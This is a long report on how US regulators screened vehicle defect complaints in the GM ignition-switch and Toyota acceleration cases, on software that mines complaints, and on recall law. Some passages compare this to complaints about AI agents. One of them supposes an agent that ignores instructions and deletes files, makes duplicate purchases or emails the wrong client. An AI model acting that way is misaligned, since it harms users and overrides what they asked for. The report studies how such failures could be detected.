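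The labels owners chose were no more reliable. The online form made them choose up to three affected parts from a list of 18, without defining the terms. ODI's first reader estimated that 50 to 75% of complaints named the wrong parts and that about 25% had too little information to judge whether there was a safety problem. An analyst who searched by part would therefore have missed many relevant complaints, even if ODI's contractors had entered every one correctly.

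### What it found about screening and decisions

That first reader was a single employee. ODI received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, or about 330 per working day, and he read them all while spending roughly half his day on other duties. If he had four hours a day for the task, he had about 44 seconds per complaint. He forwarded around 10% to eight advanced screeners, and ODI had no assurance that anyone looked at the rest again. (By 2019 the share needing further review was 43%.)

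The first reader had no formal guidance. He favoured incidents that happened with little warning. He gave engine problems lower priority, which may have made complaints about stalling less likely to go forward. Most reports of airbags that failed to inflate were supposed to go forward automatically.

In 2013, ODI began requiring notes on each review. From then until the recall, it received 926 complaints about the GM cars. The first reader forwarded 27 of them, or 3%. Eleven of the 27 alleged that front airbags had not inflated, but the advanced screeners took none of these further. In their notes, they cited "no actionable trend indicated" or "minimal hazard".

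The screeners had little training for such judgements. None of the three who handled airbags had received any training on them, and ODI had originally hired one of the three to review child seats.

ODI's managers also disagreed about how much evidence screeners needed to propose an investigation. The head of the screening division wanted a high complaint rate, a severe hazard and a probable cause. ODI's director did not think screeners had to find the cause. NHTSA's lawyers said the agency had to show severity, plus either frequency or a cause, to force a recall. Under the division head's test, nobody could have proposed an investigation of GM's airbags without first identifying the ignition switch as the probable cause, even though an investigation might have been the best way to identify it.

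ODI preferred cases that were likely to end in a recall, and about 70% of its investigations in 2011 and 2012 did. One division chief worried that repeatedly opening unproductive cases would damage the office's credibility with manufacturers. But a high success rate can also mean that an office is turning down too many uncertain cases. In 2013, ODI declined to investigate headlamp failures that had drawn about 400 complaints, partly because it doubted that a recall would follow.

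These refusals discouraged screeners from making similar proposals. One told the inspector general that he had not proposed investigating a hood that flew open while the vehicle was moving, because earlier proposals about hood latches had failed. ODI listed rejected proposals as "monitored" but did not track who was monitoring them. Half the advanced screeners regarded the label as a refusal, and one compared resubmitting a proposal to "beating a dead horse".

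### One cause under several headings

In the GM case, a single fault could look like several unrelated ones. A driver whose engine cut out and restarted would complain about stalling. Someone hurt in a crash would complain about the airbags, often without knowing that the engine had shut off first. ODI divided its screeners by vehicle system, so these complaints could go to different people.

Keeping the stall reports and airbag reports apart hid how dangerous the defect was. A stall on its own can end with the car coasting to the roadside, and an airbag that doesn't deploy may be working as designed if the impact was mild. Together, the reports showed a fault that made a crash more likely and disabled the airbags during it. ODI officials said they had not understood these consequences before the recall.

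Splitting reports of one fault across several headings also makes an increase harder to see. Suppose four headings each normally receive about 100 complaints a quarter, and chance typically moves each count by about 10. A new defect then produces 60 more complaints. If owners file them all under one heading, its count rises to 160, which is almost certainly not chance. Spreading them evenly raises each count to only 115, which could easily be chance.

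Fixed headings were only part of the reason ODI missed the switch. The trooper got past them by reading what owners had written, although it helped that he started from a wrecked car with its switch in the wrong position. ODI staff had his report and still didn't make the connection, because they misunderstood when the airbags should inflate. HeraldNet's *House panel* reports that the House committee's majority also found that NHTSA investigators had relied on outdated knowledge of airbags. Better grouping of complaints would have put the stalls and the crashes side by side, but someone would still have needed to know that turning the switch disabled the airbags.

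Complaints about AI agents could end up in separate categories in the same way. If an agent sometimes lost track of its user's latest instruction, one person might report a deleted file, another a duplicate purchase and a third an email to the wrong client. If they had to choose between "files", "payments" and "email" on a complaint form, their three reports of the same fault would be filed separately.

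### NHTSA's response

In June 2015 NHTSA published its own review of the case and accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations. It also pointed to its limited staff. Eight screeners, four early warning analysts and 16 investigators had handled more than 1.6 million records over the previous decade, with 265 million vehicles on US roads. The agency asked for 380 more employees and another $90 million, according to Autoblog (2015).

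The consultancy Safety Research & Strategies thought NHTSA had still not addressed the underlying problem. In its *Response to NHTSA's "Path Forward"*, it accused investigators of routinely rejecting evidence from outside the agency and the industry. It noted that NHTSA's review left out a plaintiff's lawyer who had told the agency that GM had covered up the defect for years.

Several of the reforms addressed specific failures in the GM case. NHTSA told screeners to look for links between a symptom in one vehicle system and a failure in another, and to consult crash investigations and early warning data as well as complaints. Crash investigators began attending the panel's meetings. When a screener left, the division chief now had to reassign any issue the screener had been monitoring. Any proposal that investigators had not decided on within six weeks went automatically onto the panel's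 next agenda. ODI also introduced the risk matrix, and owners could attach documents such as photographs and police reports to their complaints.

By November 2016 NHTSA had completed 12 of the 17 recommendations, according to a letter to the Senate from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016). Four of the other five concerned early warning data, and NHTSA had concluded that it could not use these data to test reliably which results were significant. The fifth called for a quality check on complaint screening. NHTSA had given manufacturers more guidance on reporting, but they still sorted incidents under fixed headings.

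NHTSA had promised some of these improvements before. Scovel (2014) testified to the Senate, in *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects*, that a 2011 audit had told ODI to record why its panel rejected proposals, and that ODI responded by marking each rejected issue "minimal hazard indicated" or "no actionable trend indicated". In 2013 ODI declined to investigate 32 of 56 proposals on light vehicles and documented no justification for 18 of the 32. ODI also wrote a training plan after the 2011 audit, but the inspector general's audit of February 2016 found that it had not carried the plan out.

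## Toyota unintended acceleration: complaints after publicity

In the GM case, ODI had evidence of a real fault but failed to connect the pieces. In the Toyota case, many complaints arrived after a fatal crash made the news, and ODI had to work out how many of them described a fault in the car. The complaints alleged unintended acceleration, which NHTSA defines as any acceleration the driver did not purposely cause. The term covers everything from a brief surge at idle to a car speeding along a motorway at full power.

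### The early investigations

Toyota gave the Camry an electronic throttle in model year 2002. In older Camrys a cable ran from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls engine power. In the new ones, sensors measured the pedal's position and a computer opened the throttle. When these cars sped up unexpectedly, some owners suspected the electronics.

NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) lists eight investigations of unintended acceleration in Toyota and Lexus vehicles between 2003 and 2009. ODI opened one in March 2004, after an engineer identified 38 complaints about 2002 and 2003 Camrys that might involve the throttle. News of the investigation prompted many more complaints, including some about models without an electronic throttle. ODI inspected cars, found no failed parts or stored fault codes, and closed the case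 that July.

Owners petitioned for new investigations in 2005, 2006, 2008 and 2009, each time citing the high number of complaints as evidence of an electronic fault. ODI denied all four petitions, the last because a new recall already covered the problem. In many of the complaints, the driver was parking or moving slowly, pressed the brake and felt the car surge forward. A throttle fault would not disable the brakes. ODI concluded from the 2005 and 2006 petitions that drivers had probably pressed the accelerator by mistake, according to the National Research Council's *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012), a review that NHTSA commissioned.

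The two investigations that led to recalls began with far fewer complaints, and the details of those complaints were more useful than their number. ODI opened the first in March 2007 on five complaints about the Lexus ES 350 and the Camry. The drivers had accelerated on purpose, but the car stayed at full power after they lifted their foot, in some cases for miles. ODI found that a loose rubber floor mat could trap the pedal, and Toyota recalled the mats. ODI opened the second, of the Sienna minivan, in 2008 on one complaint and one field report, and found that a trim panel could also trap the pedal.

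### The crash and the recalls

On 28 August 2009 a Lexus ES 350 sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing four people. The driver had borrowed the car from a dealer, and it contained a floor mat meant for a Lexus SUV. Investigators found the mat melted onto the accelerator pedal. Three days earlier, the mat had trapped the pedal while another customer was driving the car, but he or she had freed the pedal.

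In October 2009, Toyota filed a recall of 3.8 million vehicles to reshape or replace their pedals, and it added 1.1 million in January 2010. That month it also recalled 2.3 million vehicles for a different fault, a pedal that could stick or return slowly. The total was 7.2 million, with vehicles that needed both repairs counted twice. The U.S. Department of Transportation says Toyota later paid nearly $33 million in civil penalties, after investigations into whether it had told NHTSA about the two defects in time.

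Congressional committees held seven hearings in the four months after the January recalls. Some witnesses said they believed that an electronic defect was responsible.

### How far complaints rose

NHTSA received more than 38,000 complaints of all kinds in 2009 and more than 65,000 in 2010. Complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas rose far more steeply. The agency found 3,054 such complaints from January 2000 to 5 March 2010. It published the monthly counts only as a chart, but the percentages in its text give rough averages.

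| Period | Share of complaints | Approximate number | Approximate average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 to the October 2009 recall | 29% | 890 | 8 |
| The October 2009 recall to January 2010 | 28% | 860 | 220 |
| 1 February to 5 March 2010 | 43% | 1,310 | 1,200 |

The monthly average in the last period was roughly 150 times that in the first. Reports of deaths also rose. In the almost ten years before the October recall, NHTSA had received 11 complaints about fatal incidents, covering 15 deaths. In the next five months it received 39 more, covering 45 deaths. Half of these newly reported incidents were more than two years old.

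### Why the rise does not measure failures

Publicity can raise the reporting rate while failures stay constant, as these invented monthly figures show.

| | Ordinary month | After publicity | After a real rise in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Reporting rate | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Complaints | 10 | 100 | 100 |

An investigator who saw only the number of complaints could not tell the second situation from the third.

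Publicity also prompts people to report old incidents. If the cars in the example had already been failing at the same rate for 100 months, owners would have left about 99,000 failures unreported. If they now reported 1% of those, NHTSA would receive another 990 complaints. The month's total would be 1,090, or 109 times the usual figure, even though the failure rate had not changed.

NHTSA looked for this effect by comparing the dates of each incident and its complaint. Over the decade, owners filed 64% of all complaints within a month of the incident. Of the unintended acceleration complaints filed in early 2010, 42% came within a month of the incident and 26% came more than a year after it. Complaints about other faults and other manufacturers' cars also increased, which a defect in Toyotas could not explain.

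Old incidents explain only part of the rise. If those percentages also held for Toyotas, complaints about incidents less than a month old still rose from about five a month to about 500. Failures are unlikely to have increased a hundredfold within months, because most of the cars were already on the road. Most of the increase probably came from owners who would not have complained before, or would not have called a brief surge "unintended acceleration". But failures could have doubled, and these counts would not show it. Courts have had to decide how much weight to give complaints made after publicity, and the same question arises when posts about AI misbehaviour increase.

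### What NHTSA and NASA tested

In March 2010 NHTSA enlisted NASA engineers to look for an electronic cause, while its own staff went back to the complaints. The complaint form had no code for unintended acceleration, so the staff searched 426,911 complaints for keywords and read the 19,269 that matched. They removed false matches, older models and other makes, which left 3,054 Toyota complaints. The keyword search missed some relevant complaints. A check by vehicle component found another 146 about Camrys alone.

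Staff then sorted the complaints by the car's speed when the incident began. In 68% of the 2,244 Toyota complaints with enough detail, the incident began at a standstill or below 15 mph, as it did in 85% of those that involved a crash. Staff also followed up 488 of the 848 complaints about Camrys with electronic throttles and reached the complainant in 357 cases.

Brake tests helped to separate two groups of complaints. A driver could stop a Camry at full throttle by pressing the brake normally. Pumping the brake pedal with the throttle open used up the vacuum that assists the brakes, and prolonged braking at high speed overheated them. These effects explained why drivers with a trapped accelerator pedal could struggle to stop on a motorway, but not why brakes seemed to fail instantly in a car park.

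NHTSA also inspected vehicles from 58 crashes for data from their event data recorders, which store readings from the seconds before a crash. Six had no usable data, and 12 incidents turned out not to involve unintended acceleration. Of the other 40, one involved a trapped pedal. NHTSA attributed the remaining 39 to drivers pressing the wrong pedal, or both pedals. In 29 of these, the recorder showed no braking, and in six more it showed braking only in the last second or so.

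The brake readings are more persuasive than the accelerator readings. The recorders also showed steady or increasing pressure on the accelerator in 35 of the 39 cases, but a fault in the pedal's sensors could in principle produce a similar reading.

NASA looked for ways the throttle could open wide without triggering a safeguard, then for signs that this had happened in real cars. Its engineers analysed the software of a 2005 Camry, tested components on simulators, and exposed cars to more electromagnetic interference than European certification requires. According to the National Research Council, they found two ways the throttle could, in theory, open wide without triggering a safeguard.

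NASA considered whether a pair of sensor faults could together imitate a driver pressing the pedal. Unless the faults had particular electrical resistances and occurred in the right order, the computer would detect them and limit engine power. NASA reasoned that for every pair that escaped detection, dealers should have found and repaired many single faults. Warranty records showed few such repairs.

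The other possibility was a software error in the main processor that a second, supervising processor failed to detect. NASA found no such error but acknowledged that no practical amount of testing could guarantee there were none. All the program's tasks shared one large block of memory, which ruled out automated analysis, so the engineers had to inspect the code by hand. Warranty records were little help because an undetected software error would leave no fault code and no broken part for dealers to replace.

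NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that owners had described. Ray LaHood, the Secretary of Transportation, went further, saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas" (Work Truck, 2011).

### The case against the official account

The software came under scrutiny again in October 2013, when an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. Michael Barr, a software expert who had examined the code for the plaintiffs, testified that corrupted memory could stop one of the program's tasks and leave the throttle open, and that the safeguards could miss it. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. The plaintiffs had to show only that a defect more likely than not caused this crash, so the verdict does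 not establish how many other complaints had the same cause.

Toyota had also misled the public and NHTSA, though about the pedals rather than the software. In autumn 2009 it said its floor-mat recall had dealt with the root cause of unintended acceleration. But the recall had left out some cars that were just as prone to trapped pedals, Scovel testified, and weeks before making the claim Toyota had taken steps to hide the sticking pedals from NHTSA. In March 2014 Toyota admitted making deceptive statements and agreed to forfeit $1.2 billion in a deal that deferred prosecution. This is a reason for caution about conclusions that depend on the company's own records, including its warranty data, though it is not evidence of a software fault.

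Outsiders could not easily check those conclusions. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to find out how the two agencies had reached them. NHTSA was also withholding detailed warranty data while a request to keep them confidential was pending.

Another objection is that the complaint counts were misleading before the publicity rather than after it. By February 2011, NHTSA had identified only one owner complaint that it believed described the sticking-pedal fault for which Toyota had recalled 2.3 million vehicles.

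A survey from the first floor-mat investigation also suggests that many incidents went unreported. ODI wrote to more than 1,800 owners of the 2007 Lexus ES 350, and about 600 replied. Ten per cent of those who replied, about 60 people, said they had experienced unintended acceleration, yet ODI had opened the case on five complaints. Owners who had experienced a problem may have been more likely to reply, and some may have meant only a slight surge. But even if none of the owners who didn't reply had been affected, the 60 would be about 3% of those ODI wrote to. Publicity may therefore have brought the total number of complaints closer to the true number of incidents, though it also made the monthly counts useless for spotting a trend.

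### Causes that leave no trace

The National Research Council agreed with NHTSA's decision to close the investigation of the electronics. It also found that complaints had been good enough to reveal the floor-mat problem, but it was less confident that they could reveal faults in electronics. The complaint form had no field for the vehicle's behaviour, such as hesitation or weak braking, so staff had to categorise each narrative by hand and could miss trends. Most event data recorders saved data only after a severe crash, and most complaints of unintended acceleration involved no crash.

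The council suggested that NHTSA study adding a menu of behaviours to the complaint form and setting up a network of dealers who would volunteer repair data. It also wanted research into a recorder that would run continuously and might save its data when the car behaved oddly or at the driver's request.

Software errors, intermittent electrical faults and driver mistakes may leave no physical evidence. A driver who pressed the wrong pedal and one whose car had a software failure could therefore write the same complaint in good faith, and an inspector might find nothing wrong with either car. ODI treats unexplained brake failure at low speed as a sign of driver error. The council accepted this reasoning but said ODI should consider whether something about the vehicle had contributed to the mistake.

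In the 1980s, the Audi 5000 drew an estimated 556 complaints of unintended acceleration per 100,000 vehicles, compared with an average of 28 across all makes. Television coverage contributed to the difference. Government investigators concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. But they also found that the pedal and seat layout was unfamiliar and that a defective idle control made the engine surge, which could have startled drivers into the mistake. NHTSA's testers noticed a similar problem in the 2002 Camry, whose accelerator felt somewhat like its brake pedal.

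A user who complains that an AI agent ignored an instruction may likewise have worded it badly or never given it. A developer that logged the session can check what the user typed and what the agent did, which is more than investigators could learn from most vehicle recorders. The log would not settle how the agent should have interpreted an ambiguous instruction. If users of one agent kept making a mistake that users of similar agents rarely made, the developer would have reason to examine the agent's design, even if every log showed a user error.

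## Using software to read complaints

The keyword search in the Toyota investigation still left NHTSA's staff with thousands of complaints to read, most of which they discarded. Researchers have since tried more sophisticated methods. Some sort owners' complaints so that people can read the serious ones first. Others count similar complaints over time and raise an alarm when the number climbs.

### How free text becomes a signal

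In an invented complaint, a driver writes, "The wheel went stiff as I turned out of my street. A light came on and I nearly hit a parked van. Dealer found nothing." An investigator would suspect the power steering.

The simplest tool is a keyword list. Software returns every complaint that contains at least one term on the list. A list with "power steering" and "steering failure" would miss a complaint that describes a steering problem using only the word "wheel". Adding "wheel" would catch it, along with complaints about cracked rims and noisy wheel bearings. Analysts can always see why the software picked a complaint, but they have to guess how owners will describe a fault, which is hardest when nobody has seen the fault before.

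"Smoke words" are chosen by counting instead of guessing. People read a sample of reports and mark the ones that describe real defects, then software finds the words that are more common in those reports than in the rest. The example below shows how this might work for the invented complaint, using invented percentages.

| Word | Defect reports containing it | Other reports containing it | Ratio |
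|---|---|---|---|
| stiff | 5% | 0.5% | 10 |
| hit | 8% | 2% | 4 |
| light | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| dealer | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |

One simple way to score the complaint is to multiply the ratios, which gives 40. A complaint containing only "dealer" would score 0.5 and go far down the reading list. The score is useful only for ranking, because words that tend to appear together count twice.

Topic models don't need marked examples. They count the words in each complaint, ignoring their order, and look for groups of words that tend to occur in the same complaints. If enough other owners wrote "stiff" and "power steering" together, the model could connect the invented complaint to power steering even though its writer never used that phrase. A person still has to work out what each group of words means.

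A classifier learns from labelled examples to put texts into categories. Many recent classifiers build on a language model such as BERT, which has learned patterns of English from books and Wikipedia. They can use word order, so they may be able to tell "the brakes failed" from "the brakes never failed". Large language models can follow a plain instruction, such as "Did the driver lose power steering? Answer yes, no or unknown", without labelled examples. That makes them easy to set up, but they can give a plausible answer that the text doesn't support.

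### ODI's five tests

By 2015 ODI had been running statistical tests for years, on manufacturers' early warning reports rather than on the complaints owners sent to NHTSA. Scovel (2015), in *NHTSA's Efforts To Identify Safety-Related Vehicle Defects*, listed five:

- Crow-AMSAA, a trend test from reliability engineering, fits a curve to the running total of incidents to see whether they are arriving faster.
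- Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vehicle's set of counts lies from the typical set, allowing for the way the counts usually vary together.
- A "probability measure", which Scovel did not explain, also tested the counts.
- Logistic regression, which ODI used on death and injury data, estimates how the odds of an outcome depend on several factors at once.
- CRM-114, a text filter also used to catch spam, sorted field reports from outside the dealerships.

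Only CRM-114 read text, and it was the filter that could not open GM's newer files.

The statisticians the auditors consulted approved of running several tests. Their main objection was that ODI had not consistently established a "base case", meaning what the results would look like if no vehicle had a safety defect. Without one, ODI could not tell an outlier caused by a defect from one caused by chance. If an analyst scores 1,000 models that have no defects and investigates the top 1%, there will always be ten models to investigate, whatever the score measures. A high score is evidence of a defect only if it exceeds the highest score that 1,000 defect-free models would usually produce.

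ODI also did little to check whether the tests worked. One way to check is to see whether problems found in part of the data also appear in the rest. ODI had done this for only one of its tests on counts, when it introduced that test, and had not done it for field reports since 2009. Staff said that one test gave different results on different runs, although its developer said it should always give the same result for the same data in the same order. Management did not consider this inconsistency a problem. The people interpreting the results had no training in statistics.

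A letter from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), a carmakers' trade group, quotes NHTSA as finding that total counts of consumer complaints and field reports were the least effective part of early warning reporting, while copies of the field reports were among the most effective.

### Early experiments

Abrahams, Jiao and colleagues (2012) developed the smoke-word approach on online forums for Honda, Toyota and Chevrolet owners, according to Claims Journal (2012). Companies often used sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative a text is, to look for complaints. *Vehicle defect discovery from social media* found that this was not enough to find or rank defects. That makes sense, since an owner can be furious about a late delivery but describe failing brakes calmly. Smoke words such as "skid" and "crash" were strong predictors of defects, according to the trade magazine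 F&I and Showroom. The team's later paper, *What's buzzing in the blizzard of buzz* (2013), covers software that identifies which component a post is about.

Searching for words like "crash" is more likely to find faults that have already caused harm, and such words are specific to cars. To find smoke words for AI agents, someone would have to read and mark a new sample of reports, then repeat the work as agents and their failures changed.

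Kakde and Chaudhuri (2016), in *Leveraging Unstructured Data to Detect Emerging Reliability Issues*, used topics to raise an alarm. They took 5,259 complaints about one unnamed car model, filed between 1992 and 2014, and used the first 36 months to find topics and their normal rates. They then added complaints three months at a time and compared the number on each topic, C, with the number expected, B, given the earlier rate and how many cars were in use. When C was greater than B, the score was

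F = C × ln(C/B) + B − C.

A topic with a score above 1 counted as an emerging problem. One topic grouped the words "power", "steer", "lock", "indicator", "light" and "illuminate", and its score rose suddenly from May 2008.

This method has the base case that ODI's tests lacked. It assumes that harmless complaints arrive at random around a known rate. But its threshold is low. If four complaints are expected in a quarter, eight trigger an alarm, and chance alone produces eight or more in about 5% of quarters. A team following 20 such topics would get about one false alarm a quarter even if nothing were wrong. Kakde and Chaudhuri did not compare their May 2008 alarm with the date of any investigation or recall, so it is unclear whether the alarm would have helped.

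Viellieber and Aßenmacher (2020), in *Pre-trained Language Models as Knowledge Bases for Automotive Complaint Analysis*, further trained language models on most of a set of 502,445 NHTSA complaints. They then hid technical terms in the rest and asked the models to fill the gaps, as in "gear ___ cable failure in auto transmission". The smaller version of BERT got 12.5% right on its first guess before the extra training and 59% after training on 400,000 complaints. The models had clearly learned how owners write about cars. But the task rewards guessing the most common word, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognize something as unusual as a new defect. The researchers left open how quickly such a model could pick one up.

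### Complaints about driver assistance

*Cause-and-Effect Analysis of ADAS* (Ayoub, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied complaints about driver-assistance features such as automatic braking. The researchers searched 440,999 complaints from 2015 to 2021 for terms such as "lane keep assist" and "autopilot", and found 1,141 such complaints. They trained the language model BERT to recognise them. It scored 0.988 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its picks that were right with the share of the target complaints it found.

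The score is less impressive than it looks because the test counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the keyword search, which would have scored a perfect 1. A classifier would be useful if it found driver-assistance complaints that contained none of the keywords, but this test counted those finds as mistakes.

The test also included at most three other complaints for every driver-assistance complaint, whereas the full set had about 385. The published figures imply that the classifier wrongly picked about 0.5% of the other complaints. At that rate, it would have wrongly picked about 2,200 complaints from the full set, twice as many as it picked correctly, so only about a third of its picks would have been right. Severe misbehaviour by AI agents is probably rare among user reports too, so a classifier that does well on a balanced sample could still be wrong about most of the reports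 it picks in practice.

The researchers learned more by reading the 1,141 complaints. They attributed 71% of the problems to the vehicle and 1% to human factors. In academic papers, by contrast, human factors made up 48% of the limitations they found. They suggested that people complain more readily about outside causes than about their own mistakes.

### Language models and crash narratives in 2026

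Newer models can read a report without special training, but they do not always do better than keyword rules. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on police narratives of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas. The models had to extract six facts from each narrative, such as how the vehicles collided and whether it was dark, or answer "unknown". The study measured their agreement with the official records using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model, GPT-5.5 on its high setting, scored 0.275, compared with 0.264 for a deliberately crude set of keyword rules.

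Much of the low score is probably due to missing details in the police narratives, which averaged 35 words. All six models answered "unknown" about the light in 99.5% of crashes, and judging by the coverage figures, the keyword rules found a word for light or road surface in under 2% of cases. When the models gave an answer other than "unknown", it matched the official record 88 to 95% of the time. GPT-5.5 was right 97.5% of the time about whether a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, compared with 87.1% for always answering "no".

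The set-up may also have limited the models' performance, because the researchers uploaded a whole year of narratives into one conversation and ran each batch only once. Even so, the keyword rules are a useful baseline, and a developer who pays for a language model to sort complaints should check how much of the sorting a free keyword search could do.

### An alarm tested on the GM switch

*A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry* (Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on a known defect. It describes an alarm for complaints about a particular component of a particular model. The alarm compares the past year's complaints with a wider norm and goes off when the average score over 180 days exceeds a fixed level with 99% confidence. It went off 15,490 times on about two million NHTSA complaint records from 1995 to 2025. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then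 summarised the complaints behind each alarm.

The researchers looked back at 24 models that GM recalled over faulty ignition switches. They found alarms for 19 of them, an average of 7.4 years before the recall. The alarm for the Saturn Ion came in May 2004. The Chevrolet Cobalt's came in June 2006, nine months before an ODI analyst reported a trend of Cobalt airbags failing to inflate.

However, the researchers knew what they were looking for. They took alarms about the electrical systems of recalled models and kept those whose summaries contained the word "ignition". They reviewed these by hand and found none that clearly had to be excluded, but some summaries described only general electrical trouble. The word can also be misleading, as in the paper's sample summary about Ford Escapes that stalled. It gives "ignition timing" as a possible cause, which is unrelated to a key turning in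 its switch.

Alarms were also common. Models with at least one alarm averaged about eight across all components, and the average alarm lasted more than two years. A recalled car could easily have had an unrelated electrical alarm in the decade before its recall. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to count how many similar cars without the switch defect also had "ignition" alarms, and they did not report that number.

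The 99% confidence level is not conclusive. The researchers chose the alarm's fixed level instead of deriving it from vehicles known to be sound, so the auditors' objection to ODI's tests applies here too. Each day's score also covers a full year of complaints, so it is almost the same as the previous day's. A test that treated 180 such scores as independent evidence would greatly overstate the confidence level.

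Jones and colleagues acknowledged that they could not calculate a false-alarm rate, because nobody has established which of the other alarms reflected real defects. The system raised about 530 alarms a year. NHTSA opened 38 investigations in the year to March 2026, and at that pace most alarms could not have led to one. But screeners could manage to read about ten alarms a week, and the researchers proposed the system as a way to decide what experts should look at first.

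An earlier alarm might not have led ODI to identify the switch defect. Its staff had a trooper's report that explained the defect and did not act on it, and an alarm headed "electrical system" would have given them less information. None of these experiments compared software with ODI's screeners as complaints came in to see which found a defect first.

Two general online repair forums added little, producing only 321 alarms and none about the GM cars, though the researchers are now collecting posts from about 40 forums for particular makes. In NHTSA's complaints, alarms under "Other or Unknown" have risen sharply since about 2015, mostly for problems with software, sensors and displays that affected several systems at once. Such faults are hard to file by component, which is one reason to have language models grade whole posts, as researchers have done for AI agents.

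### The trouble with learning from recalls

Other researchers have trained software to predict recalls from complaints, and some report high accuracy. Jones and colleagues doubt these results because many of the studies split their data into training and test sets at random. Software can then be trained on complaints from 2020 and tested on complaints from 2015, which gives it information that wasn't available in 2015. Owners also write differently once they know about a recall. In Ayoub and colleagues' data, "recall" was the most common cause given in complaints about forward collision avoidance (41%), and the most common effect was that no repair was available. Software trained on such complaints could appear to predict a recall when owners were already waiting for one. A fair test would train the software only on complaints filed before a certain date and use it to predict what happened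 afterwards.

Even with the dates in order, recalls are poor labels. Many recalls start from a manufacturer's own data without any rise in complaints. Software that learned from recalls would also treat complaints about a defect that investigators had missed as harmless. Until February 2014, that would have included every complaint about the Cobalt's ignition switch. Researchers could instead use Damavandi and Astvansh's (2024) data set of NHTSA investigations opened and closed between 2009 and 2021. An investigation comes earlier than most of the recalls it leads to, but it still depends on what ODI noticed. Alternatively, experts could read and judge a sample of complaints, which is slow but does not build in the regulator's past mistakes.

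### What NHTSA uses now

People still appear to do most of the reading. NHTSA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes the database in which ODI stores complaints, early warning reports and investigation files. The database has tools for analysing data, and ODI uses its records to identify trends. The automatic checks described for incoming data are basic, such as whether dates and vehicle identification numbers are valid. The assessment mentions no language model or other AI that reads complaints, but it deals with privacy and may not cover every tool ODI uses.

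The U.S. Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, has a plan for fiscal 2026 and 2027 titled *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*. It proposes using AI to find risks hidden in "millions of words of narrative safety reports". Of its four example safety projects, three concern aviation and one concerns highway sensors.

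## Forcing a recall: court tests and the ARC airbag inflators

A manufacturer can refuse a recall whether ODI finds the suspected defect with software or by reading complaints. NHTSA then has to make its case in its own proceedings and, if the company still refuses, in court. Few disputes reach court, but the resulting rulings affect how much weight owner complaints carry as evidence.

### From request to court order

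A compulsory recall takes up to five steps:

1. ODI sends a recall request letter, telling the manufacturer that it has tentatively found a safety defect. The company can refuse or reply with new evidence.
2. NHTSA publishes an initial decision that a defect exists, along with its findings.
3. The manufacturer and the public respond in writing or at a public meeting.
4. NHTSA makes a final decision and orders a recall.
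5. If the manufacturer disobeys, the government sues in a federal district court.

The court hears the evidence afresh rather than only reviewing NHTSA's reasoning, and the government must prove that a safety defect more likely than not exists.

Many disputes end without a recall order after ODI requests a recall. GAO's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (1990), a report by Congress's audit office, examined 25 investigations that ended this way, covering about 37 million vehicles. NHTSA closed 21 of them because it judged the risk too small to pursue, in some cases after the company had recalled part of the group or offered repairs. It closed the other four because of a court defeat over brakes. By 1990 manufacturers were agreeing to requests much more often than before, and NHTSA was trying to send requests only when it thought it could win in court.

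Final orders are rarer. In January 1976 NHTSA (1976) announced that it had directed Ford to recall about 185,000 Mercury Capris whose windscreen wipers could fly off. NHTSA's April 2026 recall order for replacement airbag inflators was the first in decades, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* (2026).

Owners have less recourse than manufacturers. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that judges could not review NHTSA's refusal to open an investigation after a consumer group petitioned for one.

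### How many failures make a defect

In the early 1960s GM sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with a type of three-piece wheel that sometimes broke. NHTSA's predecessor began investigating in 1968, after the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote to it about a crash. GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with camper bodies. In 1969 it offered free replacement wheels for trucks with campers or other special bodies, but not for the rest. In November 1970 the agency ordered GM to notify the remaining owners of a defect, and GM refused.

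The government gave the court sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 wheel failures. Its statistician estimated that it could have documented 1,503 failures by contacting every affected owner it knew of. GM had fitted 810,000 of these wheels, so even 1,503 failures would be only about one wheel in 540.

In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (Leventhal, 1975), the appeals court defined a defective part as one "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation included "ordinary abuse", meaning misuse or poor maintenance that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but excluded failures from age and wear. The court rejected the trial judge's holding that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever had caused them. It also rejected GM's argument that only failures within its specified load limits should count.

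Leventhal used "significant" to mean only that the number of failures must be more than trivial. He set no percentage and wrote that the failures would not normally be a substantial share of the parts produced. Courts should consider how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how important the part is to the safe operation of the vehicle. Fewer failures can therefore be enough for a wheel than for a part the driver can do without, but the ruling contains no formula for how many fewer.

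The government must also show that the failures create an unreasonable risk. In a 1977 case about Cadillac steering parts, GM argued that the parts broke only in slow manoeuvres such as parking. According to Starr (1988) in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, the court ruled for the government without a trial because a driver whose steering part broke inevitably lost control.

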